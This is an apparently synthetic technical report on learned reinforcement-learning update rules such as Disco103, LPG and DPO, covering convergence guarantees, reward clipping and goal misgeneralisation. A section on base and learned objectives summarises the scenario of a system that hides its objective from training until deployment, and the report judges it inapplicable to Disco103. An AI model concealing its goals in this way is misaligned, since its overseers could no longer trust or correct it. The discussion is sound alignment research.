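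In a flocking task where two agents fly in wind and one can shelter the other, Disco103's performance depended heavily on how the partner agent learned. In half of the runs, the partner learned from flights the two made together, and in the other half from separate flights. Luo and Li did 12 pairs of runs at each of six strengths of the sheltering effect. Disco103's average return stayed near 0.3 when the partner learned from shared flights. With separate flights, it fell from −0.17 without sheltering to −0.49 at the greatest strength. MAPPO's average return stayed between 0.45 and 0.56 in both cases, so it performed better throughout and depended much less on how the partner learned.

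Poor settings probably do not explain this gap. Luo and Li tried nine combinations of learning rate and entropy bonus and tested the best ones in new runs. On flocking and navigation, Disco103 improved by 0.001 and 0.016, while MAPPO improved by 0.062 and 0.121. The two systems still differ in their networks and replay buffers, so the update rule may not account for the whole gap.

Further meta-training alongside partners did not help either. Luo and Li adapted 24 copies of Disco103 to a learning partner and used each to train new agents. In navigation, the original rule improved agents' return with unfamiliar partners by 0.100, compared with 0.047 for the best group of adapted rules. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share a small kitchen, the gains were 0.375 and 0.206, with wide intervals.

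The result that looks best for Disco103 came from a longer Overcooked experiment. MAPPO's agents did much better than Disco103's with the partners they had trained with (a return of 18.5 compared with 2.8), but worse with ten unfamiliar partners (2.99 compared with 9.96). MAPPO's agents spent 28.1% of their time blocking or colliding with the unfamiliar partners, compared with 12.8% for Disco103's. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO's agents had learned rigid habits that suited only one partner, while Disco103's had stayed flexible.

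But training with either method made agents score lower with unfamiliar partners. Before training, Disco103's agents scored about 13.3 with these partners and MAPPO's about 12.8. Two of the partners were hand-written programs that could already cook and deliver soup. With these two, Disco103's agents fell from 64.0 before training to 47.2 after, and MAPPO's fell from 63.5 to 11.5. An agent can score well with these programs mostly by staying out of their way, and training can make it interfere.

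Disco103's advantage may come from its agents having learned less. With their own partners, they delivered a soup in only 8.9% of episodes, compared with 46.6% for MAPPO's agents. A fairer test of flexibility would pair the unfamiliar cooks with MAPPO agents saved earlier in training, when their return with their own partners was also about 2.8. If those agents collided as rarely as Disco103's, slow learning would explain the result better than flexibility.

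## Whether a learned rule is guaranteed to raise the designer's return

Researchers have tested Disco103 on a small set of tasks, and where its agents did badly, the cause was mostly slow or unstable learning. A guarantee would also have to cover untested tasks. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some hand-designed rules under strict conditions, but apparently nobody has done so for LPG or DiscoRL.

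### Three claims and what they would need

One possible claim is that a rule is optimal on its training environments, meaning that no other η would give agents a higher average return there. A second is that the rule does well on average in new environments drawn from the same distribution. A third, which would help a designer most, is that the rule raises return in any environment, including those unlike any in meta-training.

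A learned rule is optimal only if the outer loop finds the best possible setting of η, which has about 754,000 weights in Disco103. Gradient methods do not guarantee this for neural networks, and the meta-gradient is also computed over only a few updates. In GREMLIN, DQN outperformed the learned rule on all 16 training games, which suggests that the rule could have been improved even on the games used to train it.

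An optimal rule could still do badly in some training environments, because the outer objective is an average. Suppose agents trained with one rule score 1.0 in one environment and 0.5 in another, while agents trained with a different rule score 0.7 in both. The outer loop favours the first rule because its average is higher, at 0.75.

Testing can support a statistical claim about a rule's average performance on newly drawn environments, provided the rule is frozen and the test environments played no part in choosing it. If experimenters scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and test the rule on n independent environments, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the measured average with 95% confidence. That margin is 0.04 for 1,000 environments, 0.17 for 64 and 0.68 for four.

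LPG's results on its own training tasks partly meet this standard. Each lifetime in a tabular grid world has a new object layout, so the 64 random seeds in those tests gave the rule 64 new layouts per task. GREMLIN did well on the neural games that Gaspard held out, but there were only four, which leaves a wide margin of error. He adds that the result gives little evidence of how much of the space of possible games his generator covers. For Disco57 the claim is hard even to state, because people compiled the list of 57 Atari games rather than sampling it from a larger population.

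Neither kind of evidence guarantees that a learned rule will raise return in every environment. A second rule could give the same outputs as a frozen LPG rule for every input that occurred in meta-training, but reverse the sign of π̂ for all others. Both rules would have the same outer score. If the original raises return in an environment where all the inputs are new, the second rule will tend to lower it.

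A trained network is unlikely to reverse its behaviour so exactly, since networks usually respond to similar inputs in similar ways. But this tendency comes from the network and its optimiser, and the outer score does not test it on new inputs. A proof that the rule raises the designer's return in any environment would have to be based on the form of the update.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. They note that classical bootstrapping provably converges for tabular agents, but that "LPG does not have such a guarantee, because the prediction semantics is meta-learned". Their remark concerns the prediction y. A guarantee about return would have to go further, because y could converge while the rule used it to move the policy in the wrong direction.

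### A rule that clips rewards

A learned rule can perform perfectly in training and still optimize the wrong objective. For example, every reward in LPG's 15 training environments is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose each reward were clipped to the range from −1 to 1 before the rule received it. With the same random seeds, the clipped and unclipped rules would produce the same agents, returns and meta-gradients on the training tasks.

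Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives nothing. For simplicity, assume the rule has learned to compute A2C's advantages from the rewards it receives. The table shows the results when the agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| | Certain reward | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
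| True mean reward | 1 | 2 |
| Mean reward after clipping | 1 | 0.2 |
| Advantage from true rewards | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage from clipped rewards | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The unclipped rule moves the agent towards the gamble, and the clipped rule moves it towards the certain reward. At first, the agent chooses at random and earns an average of 1.5 per episode. After training with the clipped rule, it always takes the certain reward and earns 1, a third less. More experience would not help, because the rule clips every new reward in the same way.

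This example shows what meta-training on such tasks permits, but it does not show that LPG behaves this way. Such behaviour is plausible, because neural networks already compress large inputs and clipping is an extreme form of this. A standard LSTM passes its inputs through tanh, which levels off at 1. If a unit multiplies the reward by 0.5, a reward of 1 gives tanh(0.5) = 0.46 and a reward of 10 gives almost exactly 1, so the larger reward has only about twice the effect. In the gamble, any rule that gives a reward of 10 less than five times the weight of a reward of 1 will favour the wrong action.

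With a smaller multiplier, such as 0.05, the ratio is about 9 and the rule favours the gamble. Meta-training included no large rewards, so they could not affect which of the two multipliers was selected.

Oh et al. warn that a discovered rule may absorb unintended bias from its training environments. They expect the risk to be limited in LPG because the rule receives no domain-specific information except rewards. The clipping example illustrates how rewards could introduce such bias.

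People also clip rewards on purpose. DQN clipped rewards on Atari, which let the same settings work across games with very different scores. Someone reading the code can find the clipping step and work out which choices it will distort, but a learned rule could spread the same distortion over thousands of weights, where it would be harder to find.

### What the proofs about hand-designed rules cover

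The policy gradient theorem gives an exact formula for the direction that raises expected return. For discounted return it is

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s)

where J is the expected return, d(s) is the total discounted frequency with which the agent visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a. The formula holds in any finite decision process with a differentiable policy, whatever the rewards are. For smooth policies, a small enough step in this direction raises J unless the gradient is already 0. In the gamble, it raises the probability of the better action whether the prize is 10 or 10,000.

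Repeating such steps can lead to an optimal policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves this for tabular agents that compute their action probabilities with a softmax. The proof assumes exact gradients and a nonzero probability of starting in every state. A game that always opens on the same screen violates the second assumption, and the paper leaves open whether the result still holds in that case.

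The proof also does not guarantee fast convergence. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) states the result for learning rates up to (1 − γ)³/8, which is one eight-millionth at a discount factor of 0.99. It also describes decision processes with many states in which the method needs exponential time or longer to get reasonably close to the optimum. Progress stalls when the best action has become very unlikely. In the gamble, the gradient for the better action's logit is p(1 − p), where p is that action's probability. The gradient is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so learning is 250 times slower in the second case.

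The classical argument that value estimates converge is shorter. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose no estimate is wrong by more than 1. Each bootstrapped target is a real reward plus 0.9 times an estimate, so no target is wrong by more than 0.9. If every estimate moves to its expected target, the largest possible error shrinks by a tenth each round, and after 50 rounds it is about 0.005. The argument holds for rewards of any size. When the agent learns from sampled steps, the proof also requires it to keep visiting every state and to reduce its learning rate suitably.

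### How deep agents lose these guarantees

An agent that plays Atari meets few of these conditions. It uses a network instead of a table, estimates gradients from limited experience, and has a learning rate far above the theoretical limit. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that existing convergence proofs depend on a property that standard neural networks rarely satisfy. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) calls the methods that follow from earlier convergence results impractical, even though those results concern simplified settings.

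According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), bootstrapping with a linear value function converges to a good approximation if the agent learns from its current policy's experience. This is no longer guaranteed when an algorithm combines function approximation, bootstrapping and experience from a different policy, which researchers call the deadly triad.

A standard example has one weight, w. The estimated value of state A is w and that of state B is 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. When the agent moves from A to B with a discount factor of 0.9, the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is too high whenever w is positive. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200 times as large as it was at the start.

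If episodes end at B and the agent also learns from that step, the target for B is 0 and the update multiplies w by 0.6. Together, the two updates shrink w. w diverges when the experience contains many steps from A and few from B, which can happen if another policy collected that experience.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) studies this problem in DQN, which has all three elements. DiscoRL's agents also have them, since they use networks, build value targets with Retrace and learn from a replay buffer. Their value head therefore has no general convergence guarantee either, even though its targets are hand-designed.

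Even A2C's policy update differs from the theorem, because the usual formula leaves out a factor of γ^t. The exact gradient of the discounted return multiplies the contribution of step t by this factor, since d(s) is discounted. Suppose an agent cannot distinguish its situation at step 0 from its situation at step 10, so it must go left with the same probability at both. Going left earns 1 more than going right at step 0 and 2 less at step 10. With γ = 0.9, the later loss counts for 0.70 in the discounted return, so going left is better by 0.30. Without the factor, the update adds 1 and −2 and makes going right more likely.

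In this case the update at least follows the undiscounted total, but Nota (2019) proves in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that it need not be the gradient of any function. He also constructs an example in which exact updates with this familiar formula fail as badly as the clipping rule, leading to the worst possible policy by either the discounted or the undiscounted return.

### What a hand-designed rule still has

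These results considerably weaken the case for hand-designed rules, but the designer still has the advantage of knowing which quantity A2C is meant to estimate. If an A2C agent learns the wrong behaviour, the designer can check for specific causes, such as inaccurate values, too little exploration or the missing discount factor γ^t. Each has a correction that brings the update closer to the true policy gradient. More experience reduces the sampling error, smaller steps reduce overshooting, and a programmer can restore γ^t.

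With a learned rule, more experience gives a more accurate average of the network's outputs, but no theorem guarantees that updates based on that average raise return. Even infinite experience, for example, would leave the clipping rule's error unchanged.

Knowing a rule's objective mainly helps with diagnosis and does not ensure better results. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves A2C's objective essentially the same, since the best policy stays the best. In Luo's tests, A2C still failed almost completely when he multiplied rewards by 1,000, while Disco103 was hardly affected. A designer who cares only about tasks close to those already tested might reasonably choose the rule with the better record. A known objective matters more in environments where there are no test results.

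### Reward and value as anchors

A learned rule receives the designer's reward, so it has the information it needs to respond to a new task, but it may not use it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though its observations included the reward, which was repeatedly negative. Imitation had worked well enough in training that the agent never had to learn to change its behaviour in response to negative rewards.

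LPG's inputs allow far fewer such shortcuts because they exclude the screen and the identity of the action. In the chain tasks, the reward is the rule's only information about whether the agent's first action was correct. A rule that ignored rewards would have scored poorly, so meta-training strongly favoured rules that used them in some way.

The rule receives one other signal related to success, the flag for the end of an episode. In six of LPG's ten grid worlds, objects worth −1 are more likely to end the episode than objects worth 1, and in none are they less likely to. Hypothetically, a rule could therefore subtract 0.1 from the reward whenever an episode ends and probably lose very little return in training. In a corridor where the reward for exiting is 0.05, the same rule would count leaving as −0.05, and its agents would learn to stay inside.

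Luo's test without the end-of-episode signal is inconclusive for Disco103. Hiding the signal in Catch barely changed the agents' scores, but an episode of Catch ends when the ball lands, whatever the agent does, so an extra penalty for endings would not change which action was best.

DiscoRL ties the rule more closely to the designer's return by giving it a human-designed value estimate, q, as an input. If q were accurate and the rule always raised the probability of actions with high values, DiscoRL would have something close to the policy improvement step in classical algorithms.

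The design does not impose that second condition. Suppose q is 0, 0.2 and 0.8 for three actions and the current policy is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which gives an expected value of 0.34. The design allows the rule to output a target policy of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which raises the expected value to 0.54, or (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which lowers it to 0.20. Meta-training presumably favoured targets like the first, but only for the kinds of experience that occurred in the training environments.

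The estimate itself can also rank actions wrongly when rewards are random, because the head averages compressed returns. In the earlier choice between 1 for certain and a 20% chance of 10, the head would converge to 1 for the certain reward and about 1.14 for the gamble, whose true mean is 2, so the order is still correct. If the chance falls to 15%, the gamble's true mean is 1.5, but the head would converge to about 0.82, which ranks the gamble below the certain reward.

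The rule also receives the raw rewards, so it could in principle learn to correct this distortion. But even the part of DiscoRL with a human-defined meaning does not measure exactly what the designer wants to maximise. Anyone can at least calculate this error from the published code.

### Base objectives and learned objectives

The gap between the score used to select a system and the objective the system then pursues is a central topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the process that trains a system the base optimiser and its score the base objective. They call a trained system that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it optimises the mesa-objective.

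Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to reach red things would still navigate competently, but to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

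Learned update rules resemble this framework but fall outside its intended scope. The outer loop corresponds to the base optimiser, the agents' final return to the base objective, and clipped return to "something red". However, Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude systems whose given task is itself optimisation, which they call meta-optimisation. They use "mesa-optimisation" for cases where training on some other task happens to produce an optimiser. They regard systems like RL², whose network learns through its own activations, as closer to what they mean.

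"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally over possible outputs or plans and scores them by an objective it explicitly represents. It is unclear whether Disco103 meets this definition. One pass through the rule produces targets without any known search. Over an agent's whole lifetime, updates to θ do search the space of policies, but that search involves the agent, the environment and the rule together. No one has found an explicit objective in the rule's weights, and there may not be one.

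The same paper's looser concept of a behavioural objective fits better. This is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and the system doesn't need to perform any internal search to have one. To identify a learned rule's behavioural objective, one could train agents with it in many environments and work out which reward function their final policies maximise. For the clipping rule, this is clearly the sum of clipped rewards. A rule that made agents cycle between policies might have no useful behavioural objective.

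The paper's most alarming scenario, in which a system understands its training process and hides its objective until training ends, does not apply to Disco103. Its inputs describe only an agent's recent learning, and no evidence suggests that the rule models how people selected it. The clipping example does not require this ability, since the rule does the same thing before and after meta-training.

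### Goal misgeneralisation at two levels

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in agents trained with PPO. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent's only reward comes from reaching a coin. The experimenters always put the coin at the right end of the level during training, then moved it elsewhere for the test. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

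Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training diverse enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended reward in training but stops doing so later. Both conditions can hold for a learned rule. DiscoRL's meta-training on 103 environments produces a rule that can train agents on many tasks, and clipped reward is one possible proxy for LPG.

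Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, so their definition covers a rule that maps experience to updates. They also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. For an update rule, this means that its agents can still learn a demanding behaviour there.

An agent can run past the coin even when its update rule has the right objective. PPO's objective was the return, and every training level rewarded the agents correctly. The agents misgeneralised because the coin was at the end of every training level, so their experience did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. An agent trained with Disco103 could make the same mistake even if the rule were perfect.

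Further training can correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal if the update rule has the right objective. If PPO kept updating the CoinRun agents in levels with a moved coin, they would receive no reward for reaching the end and could learn to behave differently. When the rule itself has the wrong objective, further training no longer provides this correction, because the rule determines how the agent changes. In the gamble, continued training with the clipping rule lowers the return.

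Continued learning is not always enough, even with a correct objective. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by cutting down trees, which regrow faster when more are left. The agent never stopped learning, but as it improved, it cut down nearly every tree and spent a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

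Another of their examples resembles LPG's truncated meta-gradient. Agents trained on 25-step episodes learned to collect shields, which protect them from monsters. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned reward. They had rarely encountered a world without monsters in the short episodes. Similarly, a rule selected for gains over the next five updates may still favour quick gains in lifetimes of many thousands of updates.

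### How rare the telling cases can be

More varied training reduces the risk. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. But agents in a maze kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until it varied over quite a large region.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse how many such cases training needs. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than a constant C. A share α of levels in training and a share β after deployment are distinguishing. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Their first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, training may find a policy that,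 after deployment, is optimal for the proxy but falls short of the best true return by more than βC.

A policy that follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, its average loss is at most 0.01, so an optimiser that gets within 0.01 of the best return may stop at this policy. If 90% of levels after deployment are distinguishing and C is 0.4, the policy's average loss rises to more than 0.36.

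The theorem concerns policies, but the same arithmetic applies to update rules if we replace levels with environments and the policy's return with an agent's final return. For clipped rewards in LPG's training set, α is 0 because no reward there is larger than 1, so even a perfect outer optimiser could select the clipping rule. For DiscoRL, both α and ε are unknown.

Like the clipping example, the theorem shows only what can happen. It does not model which nearly optimal policies training tends to find, and the improvement from 2% of levels in CoinRun shows that this tendency can be favourable.

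A second theorem in the paper gives a positive result when training minimises regret rather than maximising average return. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return, and training minimises it on the worst distribution of levels that an adversary can choose. A policy that ignores the true goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so the adversary concentrates on those. Any policy within ε of the best result for this objective is also within ε of optimal on every distribution over the same set of levels.

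The basic theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. A frozen rule has no information about its environment at the start, and agents lose some return while learning about it, so the bound would have to allow for that unavoidable regret. The adversary also needs access to the relevant levels. If a generator produces only rewards of −1, 0 and 1, none of its levels can reveal that a rule clips rewards. In tests by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, but some agents trained with them still pursued the proxy.

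### Has a learned rule taught agents the wrong goal?

Showing that a rule has taught an agent to pursue something else requires more evidence than a low return. The agent should behave competently and do nearly as well as possible on some other identifiable objective, and further training should improve it on that objective without improving its return. The rule should also be compared with a hand-designed one, using the same agent and similar experience, because the agent's network or the reward itself could be responsible.

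No published experiment with LPG, DiscoRL or GREMLIN meets all of these conditions. Most of the known failures do not meet the first, that the agent behaves competently. Disco103's agents on Pong, for example, barely improved.

GREMLIN contains the clearest case of learning that lowered the return. On Space Invaders, two of the five agents trained with the finished rule scored far below the untrained rule's average, although the mean over all five was higher. The rule therefore does not raise return every time. The two low scores do not show that the agents pursued another goal, because an agent that had collapsed to one useless action could score just as low.

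In Luo and Li's navigation experiment, the team improved while the Disco103 agent became slightly worse when paired with its untrained partner. If the agent had come to rely on its trained partner, that would not be a failure of the rule, since the reward depended on the pair. Luo and Li did not identify any other objective the agent was maximising.

In longer runs, teams trained with Disco103 earned more reward than those trained with MAPPO but completed the task less often. Hubinger and colleagues would call this an outer alignment problem, a mismatch between the specified objective and what people intended.

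The best evidence that a learned rule does respond to the designer's reward comes from the game Catch. When Luo reversed the sign of the reward, agents trained with Disco103 learned the opposite behaviour. For that game, this rules out the crudest kind of wrong objective, one that ignores the reward.

Multiplying every reward by the same constant leaves the order of the policies unchanged, so Luo's reward-scale tests provide less evidence about objectives than they appear to. In Catch, the agent gets 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. Multiplying these rewards by 1,000 and then clipping them gives 1 and −1 again, so a rule that clipped rewards would do equally well at both scales. Disco103's nearly constant scores over that range could therefore come from either a correct objective or a clipped one. Only a task that makes the agent choose between small and large rewards could distinguish the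 two.

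## Ways to keep a guarantee or to test a rule without one

LPG and DiscoRL leave almost the whole policy update to a network, so the form of the update does not guarantee that return will rise. Other researchers let meta-training choose only one part of the update, so that a proof about the whole update still holds. Some have searched for rules that people can read, or built guards that switch to a known method when a learned one does worse. Designers of rules without such protection have to rely on tests.

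### Learning only what a proof leaves open

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, describe a family of policy updates that share one proof. At each update, the agent replaces its policy π with the policy π′ that maximises

E_β[Σ_a π′(a|s) A(s, a)] − E_ν[D(π′|s)]

Here A(s, a) is the advantage of action a under the old policy, and E_β and E_ν are averages over states, weighted by β and ν. The function D, called the drift, penalizes moving away from the old policy. An algorithm may also restrict π′ to a neighbourhood of π.

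The drift must never be negative, and both the drift and its gradient must be 0 when the policy does not change. The weights β must be positive in every state, and the neighbourhood must include all policies within some distance of π. The drift, the neighbourhood and the weights must also vary continuously with the policy. If the agent then knows the exact advantages and finds the exact maximum, its return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the best possible return.

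The earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and a 20% chance of 10 shows how the proof works. Suppose the agent takes the gamble with probability 0.5, and the drift is 2(q − 0.5)², where q is the new probability. The expected advantage of the new policy is q − 0.5, and this advantage minus the drift is largest at q = 0.75. The update therefore raises the mean reward from 1.5 to 1.75. A second update, with the drift measured from 0.75 instead of 0.5, raises it to 2.

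Keeping the old policy incurs no drift penalty, so the agent moves only if the gain in advantage is at least as large as the drift. A negative drift could reward a move to a worse policy. The condition on the gradient keeps the agent from getting stuck. With a penalty of 2|q − 0.5|, the penalty for any move towards the gamble would be twice the gain, so the agent would stay at 0.5 forever. If the gradient is 0, the penalty for a small enough move is always less than the gain.

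Within these limits, meta-training can choose any D without invalidating the proof. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a speed of convergence, and a valid drift can still make learning too slow to be useful.

PPO belongs to this family because Kuba and colleagues can rewrite its clipping as a drift. But in practice, deep PPO agents estimate their advantages, take a few gradient steps instead of finding the maximum, and may never visit some states. One step of the proof also changes the policy in a single state without changing it elsewhere, which is possible with a table but usually not with a network, where states share weights.

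Shared weights can make the return fall even when the advantages and the maximum are exact. For example, suppose an agent cannot tell two rooms apart, so it goes left with the same probability q in both. In the first room, going left gives a reward of 1.5 and leads to the second room, while going right ends the episode with no reward. The agent then makes five moves in the second room, where each move left gives a reward of −1. Its expected return is q(1.5 − 5q), which is 0.1 when q is 0.1.

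At that point, going left is better than going right by 1 in the first room and worse by 1 in the second. The agent makes only half as many moves in the second room as in the first, so the gain in the first room outweighs the loss in the second. The theorem allows the drift to be zero, and in that case the update makes the agent always go left, which lowers its return to −3.5. A small step to q = 0.15 would have raised the return slightly. For a deep agent, the size of the step can determine whether an update helps, and the theorem doesn't give a safe size.

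Kuba and colleagues nevertheless argue that PPO performs well because of these theoretical properties. They cite PPO-KL, an early variant that raised or lowered its penalty by a constant factor, typically 1.5, depending on how far the policy had moved. These jumps make the penalty discontinuous, so the theorem does not cover the variant, which performed badly. The theorem does cover a later version with a fixed penalty, which performed well. The explanation fits both cases, but the deep version of PPO also breaks the theorem's conditions. The experiments in *Mirror Learning* used three toy tasks with one random seed each, so they test the mathematics more than its relevance to large agents.

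### A learned drift, and the formula it led to

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) uses meta-training to choose the drift. Its rule, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), uses a small network whose inputs are eight terms computed from each action's estimated advantage A and the ratio r of the action's new probability to its old one. All eight terms, which include (1 − r)A and log(r)A, are 0 when r is 1.

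The network has no constant terms, so its output at r = 1 is also 0. A final step subtracts 0.000001 and replaces any negative result with 0, which keeps the drift from being negative and makes it flat around r = 1. The drift is therefore valid, and the guarantee holds, whatever weights meta-training produces.

The search used evolution strategies on a single simulated robot, Ant, starting close to PPO's drift, and took two days on four V100 graphics cards. Lu and colleagues then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on other tasks from Brax, a robot simulator. These agents did better than PPO's in most of the tasks, even though people had chosen the settings for PPO. A version that started from random weights did much worse than LPO, despite two days of training on 350 accelerators. Both versions satisfy the drift conditions, so LPO's good results probably owe a lot to its starting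 point.

A function of two variables is easy to plot, and Lu and colleagues found two consistent features in LPO's. They wrote these down as a new rule, Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), whose drift is the average over actions of

f(r, A) = max(0, u − 2 tanh(u/2)), with u = (r − 1)A, if A ≥ 0

f(r, A) = max(0, u − 0.6 tanh(u/0.6)), with u = A log r, if A < 0

For an action with an advantage of 1, DPO retains 94% of the initial incentive to raise the action's probability after that probability has grown by half, and 42% after it has tripled. PPO with a clip range of 0.2 removes the incentive completely after a 20% rise. DPO's incentive fades sooner when the advantage is larger, which limits the damage when an extreme advantage is only an estimation error.

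If an action's advantage is −1, the incentive to make it less likely reverses once its probability falls to about 56% of the old value. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that currently look bad. On Ant, policies trained with LPO and DPO stayed more random than those trained with PPO, although neither LPO nor DPO has an entropy bonus.

DPO performed about as well as LPO, and Lu and colleagues proved by direct calculation that DPO's drift meets the conditions. DPO therefore has the same guarantee as LPO, the network that inspired it, and takes two lines of code. They warn that LPO may have overfitted to details of the PPO code they built on, which the theorem does not rule out.

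This approach searches a much smaller set of rules. LPO keeps the hand-designed advantage and learns only how fast the policy should follow it, so meta-training cannot produce a new prediction like LPG's y. However, no choice of drift can make an ideal LPO agent settle on the certain reward in the gamble. This protection depends on the rewards used to compute the advantages. If a programmer clips those rewards first, the theorem guarantees improvement in the clipped return instead.

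### Searching over rules that people can read

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes and colleagues search over loss functions written as graphs. Some nodes hold inputs such as the reward or the discount factor, others hold network weights, and the rest apply operations. The final node outputs the loss. Each node accepts only certain types of data, which rules out many meaningless graphs. DQN's loss can be written as one of these graphs, and an evolutionary search changes graphs to look for better losses.

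*Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023) appears to use the same search space. The search scores each candidate by the mean reward of agents trained with it on three small tasks, including CartPole, where the agent balances a pole. It also evaluates each candidate on 4,096 random inputs to recognise those that compute the same thing. Both the score and the comparison depend on a finite sample, so the selection process provides no stronger guarantee than LPG's.

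Language models can search over complete programs. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to rewrite one component of an update rule or to combine two rules. They prohibited actor-critic designs, value bootstrapping and temporal-difference errors to push the search away from familiar algorithms. Evaluating each candidate required training 25 agents, five on each of five tasks, and one generation of the search took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics cards.

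The two best rules came from GPT-5.2. One, CG-FPD, learns a model of the environment, plans a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans. The other, DF-CWP-CP, improves the policy by differentiating through short simulated trajectories. The table shows their mean returns on the five tasks that were not used in the evolutionary search.

| Task | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
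| Reacher | −3.15 | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 | 87.8 | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

Both rules did far better than PPO on Swimmer and far worse on Walker2d. Every method was scored by the return of each run's best checkpoint, and the evolved rules were scored after a hyperparameter search. Sygkounas and colleagues report that performance often rose and then fell before training ended, so the final agent could have a much lower return than the score shows. They describe the rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new kinds of update.

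### Networks, formulas and proposals compared

Experiments are needed to tell whether readable rules transfer better than networks. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie and colleagues compare several ways of producing the same component. They meta-train a network, then distil it by training another network or fitting a formula to reproduce its outputs. They also ask a language model, o3-mini, to improve on a hand-designed starting point. The components include LPO, LPG, OPEN (a learned optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes) and a simpler optimiser that receives only the weights, gradients and momentum.

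The table gives the results in environments that were not part of meta-training, compared with the original network.

| Component | Distilled into another network | Distilled into a formula | Proposed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | similar or slightly better | similar or slightly better | best |
| Simple optimiser | smaller copy sometimes worse | invalid numbers after training on MinAtar | best |
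| OPEN without memory | same-size copy slightly better after training on MinAtar | failed | failed |
| OPEN with memory | poor | not tried | better |
| LPG | higher average, but uncertain | not tried | not tried |

For LPO, the language model's proposals did worst on the meta-training tasks and best on new ones. They stayed close to PPO, which people had already developed for a wide range of tasks, and this left less room to overfit. The best proposal for OPEN with memory was nearly identical to Adam. These results are good evidence for starting from a known algorithm, but weaker evidence that the language model discovered anything.

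Goldie and colleagues tuned the starting algorithm's hyperparameters in each environment, including the test environments, which helped the proposed optimisers because they used the resulting learning rates. The team meta-trained each component only once, so another run could change the ranking.

The rules that most need an explanation are the hardest to replace with something readable. LPG is too large for this kind of formula fitting. It has 19 inputs in their version, so a formula covering 20 steps would have 380 variables. The same calculation gives 756 for Disco103. A language model needs a reasonable algorithm to start from, and Goldie and colleagues found no practical one that used LPG's categorical prediction.

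Reward clipping is easier to spot in readable code than in a network's weights, but a readable rule can still be wrong, because a search keeps any code whose agents score well. A proof requires someone to identify an objective and show that the update improves it, as Lu and colleagues did for DPO.

A distilled formula also only approximates the network. It can match the network on the inputs used to fit it and then divide by zero on others, which is one way a rule could produce the invalid numbers in the table. A proof about the formula does not apply to the network, so a designer who relies on the proof has to use the formula itself.

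### Keeping a known method ready to take over

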